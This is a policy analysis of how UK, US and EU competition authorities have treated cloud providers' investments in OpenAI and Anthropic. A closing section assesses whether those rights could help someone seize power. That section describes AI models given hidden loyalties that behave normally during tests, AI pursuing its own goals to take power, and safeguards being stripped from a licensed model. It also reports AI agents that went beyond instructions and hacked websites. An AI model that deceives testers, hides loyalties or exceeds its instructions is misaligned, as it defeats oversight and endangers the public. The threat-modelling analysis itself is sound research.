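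The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) leaves open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA had no reason to decide this because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25 percent.

According to the decision, Amazon's rights in 2024 included being able to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, raise concerns with them, and use Claude in its own services under a non-exclusive licence. Amazon said its engineers would use Claude through Bedrock, which would not require a right to copy or modify the weights.

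Google also had consultation rights, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The CMA thought these rights were unlikely to give Google material influence, because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and the internal documents did not suggest that Anthropic deferred to it. Most contact between the two companies concerned technical work. Anthropic also bought compute from Amazon, its primary cloud provider at the time, and appeared to have arranged its supply of compute to avoid depending on one company.

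Google's consultation rights came from a side letter, a separate agreement the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's investment. A regulator that relies on public announcements can easily miss this kind of influence.

The CMA found that it had jurisdiction in only one case, that of Inflection, a small AI company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people, as any employer may, and that Inflection kept its products and intellectual property.

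The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) tested whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting staff and buying assets separately. The CMA found that it had, because the team could continue its earlier work inside Microsoft. The staff and their shared knowledge would have been enough to meet the test even without the licence. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few UK users and put little competitive pressure on larger products, so the CMA let the deal stand.

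In the Inflection case, the CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That gave Microsoft and Inflection a combined share of more than 25 percent of UK visits to chatbot websites, although Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed no more than 5 percentage points. It is too late for the CMA to challenge the influence Microsoft gained in 2019, but that influence can still bring Microsoft's later AI deals under review.

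The same reasoning might have applied in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff. If most of them had moved, the CMA could probably have treated the hiring as a merger, and a far more important one than Inflection. The offer therefore carried a legal risk, although the CMA had not yet decided a similar case.

### Criticism and the CMA's answers

The CMA called for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and reached its decision fifteen months later. The official inquiry lasted one day, from its launch on 4 March 2025 to the decision on 5 March, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The CMA also opened and closed its Mistral inquiry on consecutive days, according to its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), but it had asked for comments on that deal only three weeks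 earlier.

The CMA said the OpenAI case was complex because there is no clear line between levels of control and because the companies changed their contracts as late as January 2025. It also had many internal documents to read. These reasons explain much of the delay, but a long investigation also gives the companies more time to change their contracts before the decision.

OpenAI's new suppliers and investors are enough to explain the CMA's decision, and Macfarlanes thought the facts supported it. Political pressure may also have made the CMA more cautious. Macfarlanes suggests the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious full review while the UK was focused on growth and investment, but this is speculation.

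The time limit is a more serious problem, because an investor's influence can grow in stages. Suppose a cloud provider gains material influence over a small laboratory in 2027, and the CMA sees no reason to investigate. By 2031 the laboratory is one of the largest in the world and buys most of its compute from the provider. If the provider still cannot decide the laboratory's policy, the provider's level of control has not changed in law, even though its influence has grown much stronger and affects far more people.

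Microsoft's investment in OpenAI grew similarly, from $1 billion in 2019 to more than $13 billion. The CMA could avoid this problem by investigating more small deals early. But it would have to guess which laboratories will become important and would impose legal costs on many harmless investments.

Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, defended its work on AI partnerships after the Google–Anthropic decision. He said the decision provided "greater clarity for businesses and their investors", Computer Weekly reported. The decision shows that an investor with no votes, exclusivity or consent rights is unlikely to have material influence, but it leaves unsolved the problem of influence that grows after the time limit has passed.

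### Powers that do not depend on a merger

A 2024 law also lets the CMA give a large company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. The CMA does not need a new deal to do this, so the time limit for mergers does not apply.

In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider this status for Microsoft and Amazon in cloud services. The group had found that each held up to 40 percent of the UK market and had lasting market power, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). But on 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open cloud investigations.

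Microsoft and Amazon instead agreed to make their clouds work together more easily and to reduce egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. The board said it would review progress after six months. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, called the approach "flexible, pragmatic", according to City AM's *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft amid cloud contract crackdown*.

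The law firm Steptoe praised the agreement as pragmatic in *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026). But Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, described a debate over whether the CMA was doing enough by choosing voluntary promises over the binding powers its own inquiry group had recommended.

Lower egress fees will do little for AI laboratories. If a provider charges 5 cents per gigabyte, moving a model with 2,000 gigabytes of weights would cost $100, and moving 10 million gigabytes of training data would cost $500,000. These sums are tiny compared with a purchase commitment of $100 billion or the work of adapting software to different chips.

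In May 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, covering Windows, Office, Teams and Copilot. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reported that the CMA was concerned that Microsoft makes its software more expensive or harder to run on competing clouds. The CMA also wanted other companies' AI tools to work with Microsoft's products.

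On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in this area (*Proposed decision*, 2026). Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA cited the difficulty of switching to other software. This status could help Copilot's competitors reach Microsoft's customers, but it would not by itself change Microsoft's rights over OpenAI.

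### Applying the test to the terms of late 2026

The CMA's five decisions predate the terms of late 2026. The table unofficially applies the CMA's method to those terms, using only public information. The CMA could see the confidential contracts and might reach different conclusions.

| Source of influence | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and board | About 24 percent; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | 14.7 percent, without a general vote or board seat | 13.7 percent, without a general vote or board seat |
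| Compute | One of several suppliers, with a $250 billion commitment | 12.3 percent of Anthropic's compute commitments | 13.5 percent of the commitments, and control of the TPU design |
| Licences and sales | Non-exclusive licence to 2032; products ship first on Azure | One of three clouds that sell Claude | One of three clouds that sell Claude |
| Likely level of control | Material influence, but less than in March 2025 | Probably just below material influence | Probably just below material influence |

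Microsoft has lost the exclusive rights that supported the CMA's findings on compute and licensing. It probably still has material influence over OpenAI, which owes it large payments and has promised to buy its cloud services for years. But that influence has fallen since March 2025, and a reduction in influence does not count as a merger.

The October 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft ordinary shares. If those shares carry full votes, Microsoft's 24 percent could block a decision that needs a three-quarters majority whenever holders of less than 96 percent of the votes took part. That would be further evidence of material influence, which the CMA already accepts, but it would not amount to de facto control while the Foundation can appoint and remove every director.

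Amazon could no longer rely on Anthropic's small size. The £70 million threshold is about $88 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in November 2024, or 2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales. Anthropic would pass even a threshold twice as high if 4 percent of its sales were in the UK. The CMA would then probably have to decide whether Amazon had material influence, which it did not decide in 2024.

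The evidence for material influence is stronger than it was then. The three cloud providers bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic has built much of its software around Amazon's and Google's chips. Anthropic has also now promised to spend more with Google than with any other cloud supplier, so the CMA could no longer cite Amazon as the main supplier when assessing Google.

But Anthropic has several other suppliers, and its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the votes. Anthropic's refusal to change its restrictions on military use, despite pressure from investors, would also be evidence of independence. An undisclosed right to veto Anthropic's deals could be enough to change the result for either investor.

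Timing would again be difficult. If Amazon first gained material influence through the November 2026 listing, the CMA would have until about 19 March 2027 to act. But converting notes into stock with no general voting rights hardly changed Amazon's power. If its influence came from compute contracts that grew over several years, Amazon could argue that it had gained material influence long before the listing, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

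## What the US and EU authorities found

The FTC examined the partnerships under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer written questions without showing that a merger has taken place or suspecting a breach of the law. The FTC accuses nobody and makes no ruling in such an inquiry. It may publish what it learns when this serves the public interest, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

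The FTC used the same power to study acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, and published the results in 2021. The five companies had completed 616 deals over about a decade without having to report them under US merger rules. Congress and the public learned how many deals fell outside the reporting rules, but the study did not make any of those deals unlawful.

### The orders and the staff report

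On 25 January 2024 the FTC announced orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, giving each company 45 days to respond. It asked for their contracts, their reasons for the deals, their internal analyses of the effect on competition, and anything they had given to other governments. It also asked how far each partner could influence the other's decisions, including product launches, prices and hiring. Both partners had to answer, so the staff could compare the investor's account with the lab's.

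The staff report came out on 17 January 2025. The FTC said all five commissioners voted to let the staff publish it, but the report gives the staff's views and does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

The FTC staff neither cleared the companies nor found against them, and wrote that an analysis of the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Some later accounts treat the study as if the FTC had reached a verdict. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* compares the result to an acquittal and says that the FTC "found nothing", while News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices* says that the FTC warned of an unfair advantage for Microsoft.

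### Ownership, influence and spending

The FTC staff found that the investors had significant equity in the laboratories and some rights to a share of their revenue. Some of the companies also recognised that an investor might eventually buy its laboratory outright, though others were less receptive to the idea. A takeover would have given the investor full control rather than influence, but it looks much less likely now that Anthropic's founders and trustees, and OpenAI's Foundation, hold the decisive votes.

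At least one partnership let the investor's executives advise or consult with the laboratory, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Even without a veto, an investor that learns three months ahead that its laboratory plans to sign with another cloud provider has time to make a better offer or argue against the plan. The staff noted that the companies had used their rights to differing extents.

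More than one partnership limited how far the laboratory could share the deal's benefits with other cloud providers. One investor wrote that it had sought equal treatment for its cloud on release dates, features, prices, sales commissions and marketing. The laboratory may have refused some of these requests.

The staff took the size of the spending commitments from press reports. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion over five years with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. Its minimum with each company now exceeds $100 billion.

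One company had said publicly that it kept investments and cloud contracts separate, with different teams negotiating each. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One investor listed the prospect of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. This is some of the study's best evidence of motive, because the company wrote the list for its own use before any regulator asked for it.

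An investor also calculated that it would recover its spending on data centres even if its laboratory defaulted, by reselling the capacity or using it itself. Losing the laboratory as a customer would then cost the investor less, but the calculation assumes that demand for compute stays high.

In return, the laboratories received discounts on compute, some of them much larger than certain publicly advertised discounts. Google was advertising about 56 percent off some AI chips for customers who committed for three years. But the staff did not study what other large customers negotiated in private, so the laboratories' discounts may have been ordinary for buyers of that size.

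### Technical and business information

The investors learned about the laboratories' models, training methods and future needs. Early in one partnership, the investor listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" as something the two companies might share. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Lessons about how to run it are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

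According to another document, an investor wanted such knowledge because it feared that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to develop the technology needed to build and run AI applications. A partnership would let it learn "the 'art' of refining" models sooner. One company also described a risk that investors would clone their partners' research.

At least one laboratory also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its investor's products. The investors' engineers gave the laboratories technical support, and the laboratories' feedback helped the investors improve their chips. At least one investor wanted the partnership partly to keep a leading laboratory from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

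The cloud providers also learn from running marketplaces where customers can choose between many models. At least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models and how often they used other companies', and used the figures to make business decisions. A provider can collect such figures about any laboratory that sells through its marketplace, even one it has never invested in. If Amazon sold all its Anthropic shares, it could still see how much its cloud customers used Claude.

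### Which partnership a finding describes

The staff anonymised or blacked out much of what the companies told them, so most details that name a company, such as Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI, come from public sources. For findings from confidential documents, the staff gave the number of partnerships each finding applied to.

"At least one" partnership may mean one, two or all three. "Multiple" means two or three, so it must include at least one of Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

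| Finding | Partnerships | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's executives may advise or consult the laboratory | At least one | Could be any of the three; the CMA separately found such rights for Amazon and Google |
| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one | Could be any of the three |
| Models on the investor's cloud must match those the laboratory sells directly | At least one | Could be any of the three |
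| Limits on sharing benefits with other cloud providers | Multiple | Amazon, Google or both had such a term |
| Access to some core technologies | Multiple | Amazon, Google or both had some access |
| Exclusive supply of cloud services | Microsoft–OpenAI, from public sources | Microsoft's exclusivity over new capacity ended in January 2025 |

In one meeting, executives at an investor whose name the staff removed agreed that it made little sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they were already paying for a partner's work. The remark would fit Microsoft, whose chief executive later testified that it had diverted scarce compute from its own AI teams to OpenAI. But it could also fit Amazon, which had invested in a laboratory while building its own models. The quotation therefore shows that one of the three investors thought this way, but it is not evidence against any particular one.

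### The three concerns

In the report's fifth section, the staff set out three ways in which the partnerships might affect competition.

The first was access to compute and talent. The investors supply compute that other AI companies also need, so they may have a reason to favour the laboratory they partly own. Suppose two laboratories offer a provider the same price for its last available chips, and either would become $100 million more valuable by getting them. If the provider owns 14 percent of one laboratory and none of the other, it gains an extra $14 million by selling to the one it partly owns.

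Chips were scarce. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity. A provider also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips, and that this was "driving hoarding behavior". These documents do not show that the partnerships made chips scarcer for everyone else. To show that, the staff would have needed to know who would have received the chips without the partnerships.

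On talent, one company wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. The staff pointed to deals made in 2024 by Microsoft with Inflection, Google with Character.AI and Amazon with Adept. After each deal, the start-up's chief executive took a senior job at the larger company. None of these deals was part of the three partnerships, so they are weak evidence about the partnerships' effect.

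The staff's second concern was the cost of switching cloud providers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure. From a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code, labelled "move to azure", the staff inferred that the move was still under way 17 months later. But the change was to the code for GPT-2, an older model, so OpenAI may have moved its most important work much earlier.

Contracts can add to that cost. The staff suggested that a laboratory might accept a longer spending commitment than it wanted to get the money and chips that came with it. It might also have to stay with the same cloud provider to receive the next investment.

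The last concern was that investors hold technical and business information that other companies lack. The staff thought the size of this advantage needed more study, particularly what cloud providers without such partnerships can find out.

### Why two commissioners rejected the concerns

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the report but dissented from its fifth section. In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson wrote that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies. He argued that the FTC therefore had to make sure those companies did not control AI developers to protect themselves from competition. He also feared that early regulation could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

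Ferguson valued the staff's description of the contracts, but he thought a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad predictions. He pointed out that the staff had themselves said that the effect on competition was outside the scope of their work. He advised readers to skip the fifth section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

Holyoak shared these concerns. She wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) that the report left no doubt about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI products and markets. She also suggested that a later study examine whether contracts between such companies include terms or design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products.

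Ferguson's criticism of the predictions is fair, because the staff heard from five companies and did not question the start-ups and competing cloud providers that the partnerships might have harmed. But a reader who skipped the fifth section would also miss the internal documents about chip shortages and the evidence on OpenAI's move to Azure. The dissent does not dispute the findings about the contracts, which are more useful for judging control.

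### The FTC's later inquiries

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman within days of the report. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* predicted that the FTC's new leaders would look more closely at the largest technology companies and AI. They have done so with Microsoft, but no US authority is known to have gone to court over any of the three partnerships.

The FTC opened a broader investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, under its previous chair, Lina Khan. The agency is examining whether Microsoft's licensing terms make it hard for customers to use Microsoft software on competing clouds. Unlike the 6(b) study, this investigation is meant to find violations of the law and could lead to a case.

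According to News Ghana, citing Bloomberg, about a third of the questions the FTC sent Microsoft in late 2024 concerned AI. The FTC wanted data going back to 2016, including the cost of training models, and was concerned that the investment in OpenAI had led Microsoft to abandon competing projects. If so, the partnership would have removed a competitor from the market even without giving Microsoft a say in how OpenAI was run.

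By February 2026 the FTC had sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, asking among other things how Microsoft bundles AI with its other software (Sophia, *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices*). More details emerged on 1 June about whether Microsoft uses its licensing terms and the AI features in Microsoft 365 to lock in customers (Kim, 2026, *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook*). The FTC has announced no finding.

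On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked external websites. This inquiry does not cover the partnerships with cloud providers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

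### Google's stake in Anthropic and the search case

The US government came closest to breaking up one of the partnerships in a case about internet search. In August 2024 a federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search. The Justice Department and 38 state attorneys general then asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, and stop making new ones, according to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*.

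In February 2025, an AI company in which Google had invested objected to a forced sale. Mintz reported that the company told the court a sale would lower its market value and make it harder to develop new products, which would help its much larger competitors. The argument has some force. A laboratory worth $60 billion that raises $5 billion gives its new investors about 7.7 percent of its shares. If a forced sale had lowered its value to $45 billion, it would have to give them 10 percent for the same money.

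On 7 March 2025 the government dropped the demand. It told the court that a ban on AI investments could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025). It asked instead that Google notify the authorities before investing in any more AI companies, which would have given officials time to examine a deal but would not in itself have stopped it.

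Judge Amit Mehta ruled on the remedies on 2 September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case* (2025). Google kept its stake in Anthropic and has since invested more.

The rise of generative AI as a possible competitor to Google's search engine played a key role in the ruling, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). Google owned about 14 percent of one such competitor, Anthropic, in March 2025. If Google could influence how Anthropic competed with it, that threat would be weaker than it looked. However, the case was about Google's conduct in search, and the court did not have to decide how much influence the stake gave Google.

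### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission can review an investment as a merger only if the investor gains lasting control of the company, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence over it. This is a stricter test than the "material influence" that the CMA found. In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI might qualify for review.

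Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She added that the Commission would ask further questions about exclusivity clauses in their agreement. EU law on anticompetitive agreements can apply to such clauses even without a change of control. Microsoft has since given up the main exclusive rights that could have raised this concern.

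Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already decided in November 2023 that it could not review the partnership, but for a different reason. German merger law also covers "competitively significant influence", which is closer to the British test. The authority dated Microsoft's influence to 2019, when OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany. It did not rule out a new review if Microsoft increased its involvement.

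The UK authority had much the same timing problem in 2025. None of the three European decisions was a finding that the partnership was harmless.

### Why competition law asks a narrower question

The Justice Department announced a joint statement in which the heads of the US, EU and UK competition authorities pledged to use their powers to promote effective competition in AI. An investor's power over a laboratory matters to them if it leaves customers with higher prices, less choice or worse products. Someone worried about misuse would instead want to know who can run, change or withdraw a model, and who could stop them.

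An investor's power over a laboratory's models and its effect on competition are separate questions. Suppose an investor may run its laboratory's strongest model for any purpose, while five other companies sell models that are nearly as good. A competition authority would probably find no harm because customers have plenty of choice, even if the investor used the model in ways that the laboratory forbids to everyone else. But a contract that stops a laboratory from selling through other clouds may harm competition without giving the investor any right to access the weights.

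Competition law is also poorly suited to models that a company keeps for internal use. Such a model has no customers or price, so it hardly appears in market share figures, however capable it is. Competition law usually allows a few founders to control one laboratory, because it mainly covers rivalry between companies rather than who holds power inside them.

Even when an authority wins a case, the remedy has to address the violation the authority proved. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, praised Mehta's decision for generally fitting the remedy to the wrong. By that standard, a court that found unlawful conduct in search would need a good reason to make Google give up shares in an AI laboratory, even if it thought the shares gave Google too much power.

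The FTC's orders could go beyond these limits because a 6(b) study does not need a suspected violation. None of the five requests specifically covered who held copies of a model's weights, or who could alter a model without the laboratory's consent. The contracts that the companies handed over may contain this information, but the staff published little of it. Holyoak's proposed question about free speech was closer to the issue of control over a model than the staff's three concerns were, because an investor could use a contract to shape a model's answers even in a market with many competitors.

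## Whether these rights could help someone seize power

Competition authorities ask whether an investor's rights harm customers. Those rights would also matter if they helped a person or small group take political power outside lawful limits. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could make such a power grab easier.

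Until now, anyone who wanted to overthrow a government has needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, so a few people could seize power without winning much support.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. A model's developers could make it seem to serve its users while secretly serving someone else, even after an army has tested and adopted it. A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

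Replacing people with AI also makes a plot easier to hide. Suppose each person in a plot has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If the plot needs 200 people, the chance that nobody reports it is below 2 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

The plotters would have to trust the AI, however, because they would have too few people to check its work. If it had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone to it as well.

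Current models may not be able to replace so many people. But Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032 and Amazon's cloud contract with Anthropic runs to 2036, so the present terms may later cover much stronger models.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mainly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Cloud investors differ because they can hold a laboratory's models without running the laboratory. Tech Policy Press has examined cloud investors' power as a problem of dependence rather than of coups. It reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control two-thirds of the cloud market and that their many smaller investments make other companies more dependent on them.

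### What a power grab through an investor would need

Someone who tried to seize power through a cloud investor would need a leading model and a way to remove its safeguards, because laboratories train their models to refuse to help with serious crimes. The person would also need compute, cooperative staff and secrecy, and would have to succeed before anyone else could stop them, for example by shutting down the servers or arresting them.

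A cloud provider might need only a small part of its compute to run AI that does the work of thousands of analysts. Suppose one copy of a future model runs on 16 chips and does the work of 20 analysts. A thousand copies would do the work of 20,000 analysts on 16,000 chips. A provider with two million chips would be using 0.8 percent of them.

The table compares these needs with the investors' positions in late 2026. "Partly" means that the right helps but leaves a large gap.

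| Right or position | Leading model | Removing safeguards | Compute | Staff | Secrecy | Nobody able to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Microsoft's shares in OpenAI | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Amazon's and Google's shares and notes in Anthropic | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Right to sell a laboratory's models | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
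| Laboratory's promise to buy cloud services | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Owning the data centres that hold the weights | Only by theft | Only by theft | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

Of the three companies, Microsoft comes closest to having what it would need to seize power, because it has both a licence to OpenAI's models and data centres. It can lawfully obtain OpenAI's released models, change them and run them where OpenAI cannot switch them off. But the licence only partly meets the need for a leading model, because it may not cover the models OpenAI keeps for internal use.

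Amazon and Google have the compute but no known right to change Claude. The law firm BCLP describes Amazon as a distributor and infrastructure provider "without direct rights over proprietary IP". When Lina Khan led the FTC, The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, but that Google and Amazon did not have access to Anthropic's. That report is old, but no later announcement contradicts it.

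A right to sell a model gives the seller little more than an ordinary customer has. A purchase commitment helps an investor only indirectly, because a laboratory that can't afford to leave its supplier may hesitate to challenge that supplier. Shares, however valuable, meet none of the six needs.

Google also develops its own leading models. If its executives wanted to misuse AI, they would probably start with those, so Google's investment in Anthropic adds little to this risk.

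### An investor's executives use a licensed model

Suppose a few senior executives at Microsoft want to use an OpenAI model to gain political power for themselves. They could have engineers take a released model and loosen its restrictions, as the licence allows. OpenAI might never learn of the change, because the public terms do not require Microsoft to disclose modified models to it.

The licence belongs to Microsoft, so executives who used it for private ends would be misusing the company's property. They would also need engineers to prepare the model and keep it running, and the contract with OpenAI would not help them persuade those engineers or hide the work from other staff. Microsoft's security staff might notice the unusual activity, and its finance staff might ask who was using the chips.

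A larger obstacle is that other people would have the same model. The government could use it to detect hacking or plan a response, and competing laboratories might have something better. The executives would need a model OpenAI had not released to have exclusive access. Microsoft's right to such a model is unclear, and Microsoft might depend on OpenAI to deliver a copy.

A model with a hidden loyalty could help someone seize power if many important institutions used it, even if it were no better than competing models. Microsoft sells software to companies, governments and armed forces, and it may put modified OpenAI models into its products. A model with a hidden loyalty could slant its advice to officials or ignore signs of wrongdoing by the people it was loyal to.

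Microsoft's licence would contribute most to a power grab here, because it lets Microsoft both modify and sell the product, and OpenAI has no publicly known right to inspect the result. Customers could test the product, but a modified model might pass by behaving normally during tests.

Even so, the executives would have to hide the change from the teams that test Microsoft's products. Companies also replace their models often, so the executives would have to repeat the change with each new version, or find a way for the old model to pass its loyalty to the new one. Each repetition would give someone another chance to discover the change.

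Microsoft could attempt the same thing with a model of its own, so the licence adds to the danger only to the extent that OpenAI's models are more capable than Microsoft's.

### An investor backs a laboratory's chief against its board

An investor could also unintentionally help someone seize power. Suppose OpenAI's board discovers that the chief executive has been using an unreleased model for his own political ends, and dismisses him. The board cannot publish its evidence immediately, and he tells the staff that the directors have made a terrible mistake.

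In this scenario, Microsoft, worried about its products, offers to hire the dismissed chief executive and anyone who follows him. Most of the staff threaten to leave, as they did in November 2023. The OpenAI Foundation must then choose between upholding the dismissal and keeping the people who can build the next model. If it reinstates the chief executive, he returns to the unreleased model, and future directors will be less willing to challenge him.

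Microsoft would need no special right to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, though hiring most of them could lead to a merger review. Its licence would make the offers more attractive, because the new employees could keep working with OpenAI's released models. But Microsoft could not vote to reinstate the dismissed chief executive or make the staff follow him.

OpenAI's board would be in a stronger position than in 2023, when Microsoft was the company's only cloud supplier. The board could now keep OpenAI's services running with Oracle, Amazon and others. Microsoft's licence is also no longer exclusive, so the board could offer a similar one to another company in return for support.

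If the board refused to take the chief executive back, he would arrive at Microsoft without the unreleased model, unless he stole it or the contract gave Microsoft a copy. He would also report to new managers. Microsoft's support would therefore be most dangerous if it forced the board to reinstate him.

Anthropic's founders would need an investor's help much less, because they already control the general vote through Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of the seven can decide how the LLC votes. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder, has no part in that vote.

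The main check on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. If those directors dismissed him, the other founders might try to overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Amazon and Google would have no general vote in that dispute.

They could still offer new compute or financing to the side they preferred. But Anthropic has ample cash, so neither side would urgently need their money. Amazon has no known licence that would let Anthropic's staff keep working on Claude there, so it could not repeat Microsoft's 2023 offer.

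### A government presses a cloud provider

A government is not seizing power when it withdraws a dangerous model under a public law and courts can review the decision. It would be different if a president used the same authority to disable a model his opponents relied on, or to obtain a copy that lacked the laboratory's restrictions on surveillance.

If a laboratory refused such a demand, the president could turn to its cloud providers. They could stop selling the laboratory's models, then stop delivering new capacity, and finally shut down servers it already uses. Their contracts would normally oblige them to keep supplying the laboratory, but a lawful government order might excuse them. They also sell services to the government and would not want to lose that business.

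The president would have to pressure many companies to stop Anthropic completely, because the three large cloud providers account for less than a third of its compute commitments. Losing Amazon alone could still do great damage. In April, Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", as Hindustan Times noted.

Taking over the model would require more than a cut-off. Amazon hosts Claude, but its contract gives it no known right to use the weights for anyone else, including the government. The president would need a law that let him seize or use the weights. He would also need engineers who could remove the safeguards and keep the model running, and Anthropic's engineers might refuse to help.

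The government did not need a cloud provider's contractual rights to act against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It sent its order directly to Anthropic, which took both models offline within hours. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026).

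Jimmy Goodrich, an export control expert, told Reuters that the order barred even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from research and development. A government can therefore slow a laboratory by restricting its staff, even if its servers keep running.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved US institutions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Semafor described his letter as the start of a system that gives the government control over the release of leading models.

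The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

This shows that a government can control who uses a laboratory's strongest model, at least for a time, but not that anyone was trying to seize power. Amazon's part was to supply information. A government would need a cloud provider's help mainly if the laboratory disobeyed the order or if the government wanted the model for itself.

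The courts might be too slow to prevent this. In Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, a judge temporarily blocked the government's designation after 27 days. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) records that the final ruling took six months, even though there was no trial. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 just 19 days after taking it offline, so a similar lawsuit would probably not have produced even a temporary order by then.

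### Who has the weights in their building

A contract can forbid a cloud provider from using a laboratory's weights, but the provider still owns the machines that hold them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that a laboratory's weights are at most as secure as its cloud providers' data centres. He was responding to a safety policy in which Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams, among others.

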